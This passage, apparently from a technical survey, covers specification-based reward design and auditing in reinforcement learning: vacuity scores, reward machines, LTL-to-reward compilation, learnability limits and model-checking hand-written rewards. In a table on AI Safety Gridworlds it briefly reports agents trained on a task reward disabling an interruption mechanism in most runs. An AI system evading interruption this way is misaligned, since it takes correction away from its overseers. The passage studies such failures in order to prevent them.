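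The floor can depend heavily on η. At the intended doorway, only the robot that always waits never collides, so the floor for η = 1 is its score, 0.005. Another robot waits 49 times and pushes on the last step if the door is still closed. It collides with probability 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so it qualifies for η = 0.99. Its score is 0 because the door has opened in every run on which it succeeds. This robot is worse than the one that always waits, but it scores better because it turns vacuous successes into failures. Scores are therefore comparable only between policies that succeed about equally often.

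Bacchiani's other comparison, the matched-reference excess, accounts for this by subtracting from a policy's score the average score of other trained policies that perform about as well. Two policies match if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their returns differ by at most 5 per cent of the range of returns.

### Six explanations

The audit assigns each case to one of six categories, which Bacchiani calls regimes:

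| Regime | What the audit finds | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause to different degrees, depending on the training method | Prefer the policy that exercises the clause, and test the others in situations that trigger it |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every training method | Record this as a property of the environment, not an achievement of training |
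| Attenuation | The clause's role varies, but not systematically with the training method | Report the variation without attributing it to the method |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the highest return is not the one that best satisfies the specification | Reconcile the reward and the specification first |
| Learnability or stability split | Some training methods find a satisfying policy reliably and others do not | Change the training setup before calling the task infeasible |
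| Ablation hazard | Removing the clause and retraining would not be a valid test | Design a different experiment |

A developer can see the trade-off and the split by comparing satisfaction and return across training methods. Detecting matched excess, invariance and attenuation requires the vacuity score, because satisfaction and return can be identical in those cases.

### Results on standard environments

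Bacchiani trained agents with three rewards. The "task" reward is the environment's own and does not depend on the specification. The agent receives the "sparse" reward at the end of an episode if the run satisfied the specification. The "shaped" reward adds feedback during the episode about how close the run is to satisfying it. Most experiments used 50 random seeds per reward. The agents used Q-learning, with a table that stores a value for each combination of state, action and time step, and Bacchiani compared the result with the exact optimum.

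FrozenLake supplied the only case of matched excess. Successful agents had the same return under all three rewards, but used the reset rule to different degrees:

| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Agents with the sparse reward avoided the rule more often than comparable agents, and agents with the shaped reward avoided it less often. The audit compares the policies with one another, so the three means add up to about zero and rank the rewards without showing how often agents exercised the rule in absolute terms. To rule out an accident of the setup, Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times smaller and ten times larger, another learning algorithm and different learning settings. The experiment still used one small grid and a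 rule chosen for the audit, so it shows that a reward can have this effect but not how common the effect is.

In Taxi, another standard environment, the specification required the agent to visit a maintenance location after a warning. Every trained agent avoided the warning, so this requirement was vacuous under all three rewards. Bacchiani classifies this as invariance, which requires either uniform results or a floor that proves the environment forced them. Uniform results are weaker evidence, since all the agents may have avoided the warning because that was easier. The Taxi experiment also used only five seeds per reward.

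In OfficeWorld, an agent collects coffee and mail and takes them to an office. In one variant, the agents could avoid hazardous decorations without any disadvantage, so the clause about avoiding them never constrained the agents. In the other, the specification allowed the agent to collect coffee and mail in either order. Each order was unused in roughly half of the runs, with no clear difference between rewards. This is attenuation, and the vacuity is harmless because an agent that collects the coffee first doesn't need the clause that permits collecting the mail first.

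### Results on published safety tasks

Bacchiani also rebuilt six published tasks as finite MDPs, three of them from Alshiekh and colleagues' work on shields. In one of those three, a water tank, the audited clauses require the valve to keep its setting after a switch. Agents with the sparse and shaped rewards almost always satisfied the specification. Their vacuity score was 0 because the controller has to switch the valve, so the clauses always matter. The policy with the highest task return violated the specification more often.

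The other two tasks were grids in which the agent visits colours in a set order while avoiding hazards. On the smaller grid, none of the 28 agents with the task reward learned a satisfying policy in up to 1 million episodes, and none of the 28 with the sparse reward did in up to 2 million. All 28 agents with the shaped reward succeeded within 3,000 episodes. On the larger grid, all 11 agents with the shaped reward succeeded, but none of the 11 with the task reward or the 11 with the sparse reward did. The successes prove that a satisfying policy exists, whereas the failures alone might have led a developer to suspect that the specification was unrealizable.

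The remaining tasks come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a DeepMind suite of small environments built to expose faulty specifications:

| Task | What the agent should do | Task reward | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Interruptibility | Reach the goal without disabling the interruption mechanism | Disabled it in 47 of 50 runs | Never disabled it | Never disabled it |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid punishable behaviour even when no supervisor is present | Satisfaction 0.5 in all 50 runs | Satisfaction 0.5 in all 50 runs | Satisfaction 1 in all 50 runs |
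| Whisky-and-Gold | Reach the gold without drinking whisky, which makes later actions unreliable | Satisfaction 1 in 27 of 50 runs | Satisfaction 1 in all 50 runs | Satisfaction 1 in all 50 runs |

In Safe Interruptibility, the agents that left the mechanism alone reached a satisfaction probability of only 0.5, but no policy can do better there, so this does not indicate a training failure. In Whisky-and-Gold, the best policy for the task reward is safe, and agents with that reward recovered when Bacchiani trained them longer. Both cases show why a satisfaction probability should be compared with the exact optimum.

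### Dropping a clause and retraining

The obvious way to find out whether a clause influenced training is to remove it, retrain the agent and compare the two policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative. Let φ_strong be the full specification and φ_weak a weaker version, so that every run that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak. Suppose some policy satisfies φ_strong with probability 1. The argument then takes two steps:

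1. The policy also satisfies φ_weak with probability 1.
2. A reward for satisfying a specification is highest when the probability of satisfaction is 1, so the same policy is optimal for both specifications.

The theorem also covers Bacchiani's shaped reward. At each step, this reward adds the change in a quantity Φ that measures progress. Over an episode, these changes sum to the final value of Φ minus its initial value. The initial value does not depend on the policy, and the final value depends only on whether the run satisfied the specification. The expected return is therefore c + k · Pr[φ], with c constant and k positive, so the optimal policies are the same as for the sparse reward.

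In FrozenLake, both eight-move routes are optimal with or without the reset rule. If an agent trained with the rule takes the route through "act" and "reset", and an agent trained without it takes the other route, the difference may be due only to how the learning algorithm chose between equally good policies. If both agents take the same route, the rule may still have ruled out other behaviour. It would be more informative if the agent trained without the rule visited "act" and never reset. That policy would be optimal only without the rule, so the rule would at least have changed which policies were optimal.

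Before retraining, Bacchiani checks whether each weakened formula is a constant, is equivalent to the original in that environment, or is identical to the result of weakening a different part. The doorway clause is an example of the third problem. Replacing "passed" with "true" makes the clause always true, and so does replacing "open" with "false", so retraining could not show which of the two parts had mattered.

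To see how common such defects are, Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from work on reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards. These specifications contain 4,526 parts that could be weakened. The audit flagged 3,482 of them because weakening them collided with the result of weakening another part. A second check, which flagged some of the same parts, found 1,297 that the whole formula requires. Only 631 parts, or 14 per cent, passed the screening. The high collision rate is not surprising, since any implication a → b has the same defect as the doorway clause. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures show whether retraining experiments would be valid, not how often trained policies satisfy specifications vacuously.

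A valid experiment needs objectives that do not share optimal policies. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents to reach the goal through the "act" square and 50 to reach it without entering that square. Both objectives are fully achievable and give the same task return, but no run can satisfy both. Every agent learned its objective. Bacchiani then compared how often the two groups visited each state, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. The squared discrepancy was 0.618, compared with the 0.026 that differences between random seeds would explain (p = 0.0005).

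Agents that learn opposite instructions have to behave differently, so this result was almost certain in advance. Bacchiani presents it as a positive control, which confirms that the measurement detects an influence when there is one. The experiment does not measure how much the reset rule influenced the original agents.

### Larger environments

Every environment in the study is a small, finite MDP, so Bacchiani could calculate the scores and floors exactly. For a neural network that controls a real robot, a developer would have to estimate them. The score itself is fairly easy to estimate, because a program can check φ and φ⁺ on each simulated run. However, only successful runs count, and a developer needs many of them if the trigger is rare.

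The floor is harder to estimate, because runs of one policy provide little information about what other policies could achieve. Bacchiani suggests optimisation from samples or statistical model checking, and acknowledges that the regimes would then be statistical claims. Exact calculation remains practical for small, safety-critical components such as protocol controllers and shields.

An incorrect model can also make the audit identify the wrong cause. Suppose a developer estimates the waiting robot's score from runs in the faulty training code, where p is 0, but computes the floor from a handwritten model in which p is 0.1. The score is 1 and the floor is 0.005, so the developer would attribute almost all of the vacuity to the robot, when the actual cause is that the door never opens in the training code.

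## Compiling a specification into a reward

A program can automatically build a reward like Bacchiani's sparse one, which an agent earned only if its run satisfied the specification. The designer then states what should happen and doesn't have to choose how many points each event is worth. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method in four steps:

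1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads labels and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.
2. Combine the automaton with the MDP, so that each state records both the situation in the environment and the state of the automaton.
3. Attach rewards to the combined model so that a high return corresponds to acceptance.
4. Train an agent with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning.

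### Reward machines

For "pass the door and never collide", or F passed ∧ G ¬collision, the automaton needs three states:

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | neither | Start | 0 |
| Start | passed | Passed | 1 |
| Start | collision | Collided | 0 |

Passed and Collided need no further rows because the episode ends in both. The table describes a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads labels and issues rewards. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine has a set of states U, an initial state u₀, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. When the environment moves to a state s′ with labels L(s′), the machine moves from u to δᵤ(u, L(s′)) and issues the reward δᵣ(u, L(s′)). People can also draw these machines by hand and choose any rewards, as Gu did for driving.

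The doorway task hardly requires the machine's memory. But suppose the robot has to press a button before it passes, and the environment doesn't record whether it has done so. The reward for passing then depends on the past, so the machine needs a further state, Pressed, and gives a reward of 1 only if the robot passes while the machine is in that state. In the combined model, "door closed, button not pressed" and "door closed, button pressed" are different states, so a memoryless policy can press the button in the first and wait in the second.

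The combined model moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm doesn't need P. After each step in the environment, it reads the new labels and updates the machine's state. Since the machine is known, the algorithm can also compute the reward the same step would have earned from each of the machine's other states, and train on those hypothetical steps too.

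The agent has to observe the machine's state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that an earlier framework, RMLGym, hid that state from the agent. The same action in the same visible state could then earn different rewards, which looked random to the agent.

If the machine gives a reward of 1 once for a satisfying run and rewards are not discounted, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The best possible return is therefore Pmax, which is 0.995 at the intended doorway.

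### Where the translation goes wrong

In the faulty doorway, where p is 0, no policy can pass:

| Policy | Original reward, p = 0 | Compiled reward, p = 0 | Compiled reward, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | −50 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Push at once | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The original reward favours the collision. The compiled reward removes that incentive but gives the robot no reason to avoid a collision, because a run that breaks one half of the formula earns as much as a run that breaks both. Whether the trained robot waits or pushes therefore depends on arbitrary factors such as its initial values.

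One repair is to subtract a penalty c for each collision, so that the expected return becomes Pr[passed] − c · Pr[collision]. With p = 0, waiting is then better than pushing, but in other environments the penalty can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy passes in 90 per cent of episodes and collides in the other 10, while a second passes in 85 per cent and never collides. The first policy ranks higher under the formula, but any penalty above 0.5 ranks the second higher. In a finite MDP, a small enough penalty would only break ties, but how small it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. A designer who prefers the second policy should change the requirement, since the formula doesn't express that preference.

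*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) treats safety separately. The designer lists several formulas, each with a weight. Once a run violates a safety formula, the reward monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less on every later step, regardless of the other formulas. A robot at the faulty doorway would then get more reward by waiting than by pushing. But the monitor for G ¬collision also gives a reward on every safe step, which can encourage delay. If the robot could stay back from an open door for all 50 steps, it would collect 50 safety rewards. Passing on the first step would be better only if the reward for passing exceeded 49 safety rewards.

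The timing of the reward can also make return an unreliable measure of whether the specification is satisfied. The doorway's machine can give the reward as soon as the robot passes because the episode ends there. If the episode continued, the robot could collect the reward and then collide. To prevent this, the machine would have to give the reward at the end of the episode or take it back after a collision.

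Another mistake is to give a reward of 1 for every step spent in the accepting state. Suppose a 50-step episode continues after the robot passes. A policy that passes on the first step with probability 0.6, and otherwise never passes, would earn 30 on average. A policy that always passes on step 40 would earn 11, even though only the second policy is certain to satisfy F passed.

A correct translation also reproduces the formula's own weaknesses, including full payment for vacuous satisfaction.

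### Tasks without an end

A patrol robot that must visit a station again and again (GF station) never reaches a point at which it has succeeded, so the automaton for such a task has to accept or reject infinite runs. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some temporal formulas, such as FG left ("eventually stay in the left room forever"), so early work used deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, and each pair has a "bad" set and a "good" set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits bad states only finitely often and good states infinitely often.

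Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues turned this condition into a reward in 2014. For a given pair, the agent receives a positive reward in good states, a negative reward in bad states and no reward elsewhere. This method can fail when the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty but can't satisfy any single pair with certainty.

For example, suppose a robot must eventually stay in the left room forever or in the right room forever. A button sends it to one of the two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and it stays there. A slide takes it to the left room with probability 0.6 and otherwise drops it into a pit. The formula has one pair for each room. With rewards of 1 for good states and −1 for bad ones, the long-run averages are:

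| Action | Probability of satisfying the formula | Average reward, left pair | Average reward, right pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |

The slide has the highest average, although the button always satisfies the formula. The pair has to match the room where the robot lands, and nobody knows in advance which room that will be.

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) replaced Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which they say avoids the difficulties of earlier proposals. Such an automaton may offer choices at first, but it is deterministic once it enters the part containing its accepting states. The agent makes these choices by taking additional actions. In the example, the robot presses the button, sees that it is in the left room, and then commits to "left from now on".

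Hahn and colleagues then reduce the infinite task to reaching a target. Each time the automaton accepts, the run continues with probability ζ and otherwise jumps to an artificial target state. A run that accepts forever reaches the target with probability 1, but a run that accepts only n times still reaches it with probability 1 − ζⁿ, which is 0.096 for n = 10 and ζ = 0.99. This second probability should be 0, and it approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and Alur and colleagues note that some reductions of this type come with a proof that a suitable parameter exists but no method for computing it.

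### Limits on translation and learning

Alur and colleagues prove that no single discounted reward preserves the best policies for "eventually reach the goal" in every environment with the same states, actions and labels. This holds even for reward machines and for rewards that depend on the whole history.

Their proof uses a choice between two actions. The risky action reaches the goal immediately with probability p₁ and otherwise fails forever. The slow action leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with a small probability on each step. If that probability is 0, the slow action never succeeds, so with p₁ = 1 a correct reward has to favour the risky action by some margin. If the probability of leaving is then raised slightly above 0 and p₁ is lowered slightly below 1, the slow action reaches the goal with certainty and is the right choice. But it usually gets there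 so late that discounting makes its success nearly worthless, and the same reward still favours the risky action.

With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99, p₁ = 0.9 and a probability of 0.001 of leaving the waiting state, the risky action is worth 0.9 and the slow one about 0.09. Increasing γ to 0.99999 raises the slow action's value to about 0.99 and corrects the ranking, but a slow enough environment would reverse it again.

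*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that the difficulty remains even if the algorithm works with the formula directly. Its finite-sample guarantee requires the learned policy to be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy. The paper proves that an algorithm with this guarantee exists for a formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. The formula "a holds now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F goal and G ¬collision do not.

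The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In the first, the left lever leads to the goal with probability p and the right lever leads to a trap with probability p. In the second, the levers are swapped. Otherwise, pulling a lever does nothing. After N pulls, the probability of having seen any effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and an agent that has seen nothing can only guess. The number of samples must therefore satisfy

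N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives 1,609 pulls if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough. Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms in this environment with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90 per cent of attempts rose steeply as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give such guarantees for safety formulas.

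### Ways around the limits

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has only 50 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of at most 0.00005, so choosing the wrong lever lowers the probability of success by no more than that. In general, an event too rare to observe during training is unlikely to happen before the deadline, so missing it barely affects the result. The doorway, with its 50-step limit, belongs to this class. The guarantee doesn't show that the deadline is reasonable. If the deadline is too short, even the best policy will nearly always fail, and the guarantee only ensures that the learned policy performs almost as well as that one.

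Another option is to assume more about the environment, such as a known minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities. The sampling method of Kueffner and colleagues makes this assumption, which rules out arbitrarily rare events. An algorithm can also return a policy together with whatever error bound it has established, though Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

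Discounted logics change the meaning of the formula instead. "Eventually" then gives less credit for reaching the goal later, so the formula and a discounted reward can agree. In the example of the two actions, both would favour the risky one. That suits a designer who values speed, but not one who meant that the agent must arrive, however long it takes. Setting Hahn's parameter ζ below 1 also relaxes the formula. Yang and colleagues conjecture that algorithms can learn such relaxed objectives with finite-sample guarantees for any fixed parameter, since this is possible for discounted rewards.

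Average reward avoids the bias against late success. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent reaches the goal. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever reaches it and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success. A similar machine works for safety.

The same approach fails for GF station if a single machine that reads only labels has to work in every environment. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit. A robot that is certain to visit once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001. A robot that has a 0.9 chance of staying in the station forever averages 0.9, although it violates the requirement with probability 0.1. Alur and colleagues show that every such machine has this weakness. A finite machine must repeat its states during a long stretch without a visit, so if visits are rare enough, the average reward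 is almost the same as if the visits had stopped.

Their proof left open whether a machine adapted to each environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) answers this with a translation to average rewards that preserves optimal policies. The ω-regular languages are those recognised by Büchi automata, and they include everything linear temporal logic can express. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work for tasks that never end. Preserving optimal policies doesn't make them quick to find, and Yang and colleagues note that average-reward learning needs further assumptions for finite-sample guarantees.

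### Graded satisfaction

If an agent receives a reward of 1 only when it satisfies the specification, the reward gives it no information until it first succeeds, which may never happen on a long task. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore use a logic in which labels and formulas have values between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. F takes the highest value over the run and G the lowest. For a cart that balances a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians, so a tilt of 0.05 gives 0.76. The monitor stores the highest and lowest values in registers, so it can issue a reward on every step.

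Adalat and Belardinelli compared three rewards in 12 standard environments: the handwritten one, a true-or-false monitor and a graded monitor. Agents in the small grid environments used Q-learning, and those in the continuous control tasks used PPO. Since the rewards have different scales, they defined a separate measure of task completion from 0 to 100 per cent, which the agents never received. They measured it at the end of each training episode and averaged it over all episodes and runs, so the results reflect the speed of learning as well as the final policy.

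| Environment | Handwritten | True-or-false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Cartpole | 44.67 | 30.92 | 33.34 |
| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.33 | 84.38 | 84.95 |
| Taxi | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.78 | 7.43 | 14.43 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 |
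| Island Navigation | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 |
| Sokoban | 50.23 | 52.00 | 53.15 |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, all except Frozen Lake, though often by only a point or two. The handwritten reward was best in nine environments. Adalat and Belardinelli attribute part of this gap to building the graded labels only from the agent's own observations and actions, whereas some handwritten rewards use further information. In small grids, a graded label such as distance to the goal can also mislead the agent, because it ignores obstacles.

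The largest improvement, from 5 to 95 per cent in Acrobot, can't be attributed to grading alone, because the two specifications also rewarded different things. The agent's task is to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height. The true-or-false specification rewarded only reaching that height, apart from a time penalty. The graded one also rewarded upward speed and gave the height five times as much weight. The measure of task completion can also favour grading. In Cartpole it is the average of "balanced" and "goal reached", the two quantities that the graded monitor rewards.

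### Time, counting and real-valued signals

An ordinary reward machine records the order of events but not how much time passes between them. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to the machine, like those in the timed automata that UPPAAL uses, and lets the agent choose how long to wait before each action. A timed machine can, for example, reward a taxi for picking up its passenger by time 14.

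If time is continuous, there may be no best policy. Suppose the machine requires a wait longer than zero and every moment of waiting reduces the reward. Then for any wait, a shorter one earns more reward. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies whose value is close to the best possible.

Clocks also enlarge the combined model. Combining a 500-state taxi environment with a six-state machine gave 51,000 states with whole-number clocks and about 1.4 million with an abstraction of continuous time. During training, the agent visited only 1,050 and 3,148 of them, respectively. Many of the unvisited states are unreachable, so these figures overstate how much work learning saves.

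Roy and colleagues also tested a taxi task with three timing constraints. The taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within 15 more. The agent didn't learn to complete the task reliably when its only reward was 1 for finishing all of it, but it succeeded when it also received rewards for each stage. Someone had to choose those additional rewards, though, and they can introduce the errors that compilation was meant to avoid.

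Finite machines can't count without limit either. For the task "go north any distance, then the same distance south", a machine would need a different state for every distance. Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language, which can store the distance in a variable, so the resulting machine may have infinitely many states. After each event, the monitor returns one of four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false or false. "Currently false" means the run doesn't satisfy the specification yet but still could. The designer can assign a reward to each verdict.

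*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) allows formulas to refer directly to data. A warehouse robot's formula can state that the robot is within a distance r of an object, that the object's identifier is H123 and that it weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates these conditions, so nobody has to write a separate labelling function for each one. Olivieri and colleagues describe such handwritten functions as error-prone and hard to reuse. A threshold in the formula can still be wrong, but anyone reading the formula can see it.

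Each formula in STL, the logic for real-valued signals, has a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from the boundary between satisfying and violating it. Many methods use this score as the reward, which can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1. Another satisfies it with a margin of 1 in half of its runs and violates it by 0.1 in the rest. Their average scores are 0.1 and 0.45, so maximising the average reward selects the less reliable policy.

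Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead compile the formula into a timed automaton and reward acceptance. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward r and the discount factor is 1 − r. If the automaton accepts on every step, the return is r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + …, which sums to 1. They state that any policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A lower return gives only a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction.

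The machine must also store every deadline that is still running. The implementation has room for 50 entries and treats any deadline that doesn't fit as a failure, so running out of memory can lower the return but can't make a bad policy look perfect.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with PPO in five simulated control tasks, with five random seeds and 400,000 training steps each. The full specification required the agent to visit a region on one side and then one on the other, return to the centre within 30 steps after each visit, and never leave a safe interval. Agents trained with the compiled reward learned to satisfy this specification in all or nearly all test episodes. Agents that received the robustness score and a record of past observations did much worse once the specification included the 30-step limit. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 in every state, so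 they didn't test the separate discount factors that the theory assigns to accepting and non-accepting states.

### Noisy labels

All of these machines depend on their labels, and a single false label can have a lasting effect. Suppose a camera at the faulty doorway wrongly reports "passed" on 1 per cent of steps. The machine moves to Passed after the first false report and gives the reward. A robot that waits for 50 steps would receive the reward in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, of episodes, although the door never opens. The learning curve would look like that of a partly successful agent that needs more training.

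One response is to keep probabilities instead of definite labels. In a neural reward machine, a network estimates the probability pⱼ of each possible label j from the raw observation. The machine's state becomes a list of probabilities q, which it updates by

qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ · qₜ₋₁Tⱼ,

where the matrix Tⱼ contains the machine's transitions for label j. If the network assigns "passed" a probability of 0.01 on each of 50 steps, the machine's probability of having passed rises to the same 39 per cent. This is correct if the network's probabilities are accurate and the errors on different steps are independent. If one patch of glare causes the doubt on all 50 steps, the machine counts the same evidence 50 times.

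Bozkurt and colleagues use assumed noise to encourage safer margins. Their machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a robot exactly on the edge of a target region counts as inside it with probability 0.5. Agents trained this way generally kept larger margins than agents trained with definite labels, but satisfied the specification about as often. The designer chooses the noise model, so these results don't show how well the method works with real sensor errors.

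Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, go further and learn both the labels and the machine from observations and rewards. Their agents had to visit items on a map, sometimes in a set order and sometimes while avoiding other items. They saw either their coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. Over five runs per task, they generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent neural network, the standard way to give an agent memory. The advantage was clearest on tasks that involved avoiding items, where each violation produced an immediate negative reward.

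Dewidar and Umili gave the program the correct number of labels, which a developer often wouldn't know. The method also needs an environment that already issues the right rewards, because the program fits its machine to them. If a false "passed" label triggers a reward, the learned machine will reproduce the error.

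## Checking a hand-written reward before training

Instead of compiling a reward from a formula, many designers write it by hand. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed simply add up separate terms for goals such as safety and progress. Others give each term a weight:

r = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort + w₄ · traffic rules

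The weights in a hand-written reward determine how much of one goal an agent will give up for another, but it is hard to predict this trade-off from the weights alone. Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic way to validate such a reward and called for one. A model checker can do much of this validation if it has a model of the environment.

### The policy that the reward favours

The most direct test has three steps:

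1. Compute the policy with the highest expected return in the model.
2. Fix that policy, which leaves an induced Markov chain.
3. Check the chain against the specification.

The test involves no learning, so a bad result points to the reward or the environment and not to the training algorithm. For the doorway, let Vₙ be the highest expected return with n steps left. Then V₀ = 0 and

Vₙ₊₁ = max( −20, −1 + 10p + (1 − p)Vₙ ),

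where the first value is for pushing and the second for waiting. With p = 0.1, the second value is always 0, so the best policy waits at every step. Its chain has a collision probability of 0 and passes the door with probability 0.995.

With p = 0, the best policy pushes immediately and gets a return of −20 instead of −50, and the checker reports a collision probability of 1. This result depends on the time limit. With fewer than 20 steps left, waiting gives a higher return than colliding, so the same reward would pass the test if episodes lasted only ten steps.

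The test also finds faults that the query `Pmax=? [F "passed"]` misses, because a reward can favour a collision even when the door works. Each wait has an expected reward of 10p − 1, and a robot that always waits makes (1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰)/p waits on average. Its expected return is therefore

W = (10p − 1) · (1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰) / p.

| p | Probability of passing by waiting | Return from waiting | Best first action |
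|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −50 | push |
| 0.01 | 0.395 | −35.5 | push |
| 0.02 | 0.636 | −25.4 | push |
| 0.0272 | 0.748 | −20.0 | about equal |
| 0.05 | 0.923 | −9.2 | wait |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0 | wait |

The best first action changes at p ≈ 0.027. Just below that value, a guaranteed collision has a higher expected reward than a risk-free option with a 75 per cent chance of passing.

A developer who has an estimate of p can compare the estimate's interval with the threshold of 0.027. With 100 openings in 1,000 waits, the interval runs from 0.057 to 0.143, so the reward is acceptable for every value in it. With ten openings in 100 waits, the interval extends almost to 0, so the reward might favour pushing.

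Several policies can share the highest return, and a solver usually returns only one of them. A careful check keeps every action that attains the maximum and computes the highest collision probability over the policies that use only those actions. Under the reward compiled from "pass and never collide", for example, every policy at the faulty doorway earns 0, so all are optimal. The solver might return the policy that waits, but the careful check gives a collision probability of 1.

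Near-ties in return are also a warning. At p = 0.03, waiting returns −18.2 and pushing returns −20, so a learning algorithm that stops slightly short of the optimum could still end up pushing.

The check must also use the same discount factor as training. At the faulty doorway, waiting lowers the return by 39.5 with γ = 0.99, and the best policy still pushes. With γ = 0.9, waiting lowers it by 9.9, so the best policy waits. A developer who checked the reward with γ = 0.9 but trained with γ = 0.99 would therefore miss that the best policy pushes.

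### How large a penalty has to be

At the faulty doorway, the penalty for a collision has to exceed 50. A penalty above 50 also works for every other value of p, since waiting never has an expected return below −50. But if the time limit is raised to 200 steps, the penalty has to exceed 200, so changing an apparently unrelated setting can make a previously safe reward unsafe.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove under general conditions that some finite penalty is always enough, and that larger ones do not harm optimality. They add that it is often impossible to compute the smallest sufficient penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) instead finds a penalty that is certainly large enough, by comparing the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min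 and r_max, that an unsafe action leads to a crash within H steps, and that the agent receives −c on every step after the crash. The comparison is then

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ),

which holds if c > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c has to be about 0.11 if the crash comes within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 and 151 within 500. Discounting gives a later crash less weight, so the penalty has to be larger.

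Making the penalty very large can slow down learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents trained with small penalties entered the lava, while large penalties lengthened training. Their formula for the smallest safe penalty depends on how long an episode can last and on how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends safely. Computing these quantities exactly requires considering every policy, so the agent instead estimates the penalty from its own value estimates as it learns.

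*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes the reward so that the result can be checked afterwards. If the best achievable value under the changed reward is at least 0, the policy that attains it is also the best safe policy under the original reward.

These results concern policies that avoid the unsafe states altogether, or as far as possible. A designer may instead want to allow a small collision probability, and a penalty can't express such a bound. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) makes this point when it says that a reward only trades collisions off against progress. Suppose an environment offers three policies, and the designer will accept a collision probability of at most 0.05:

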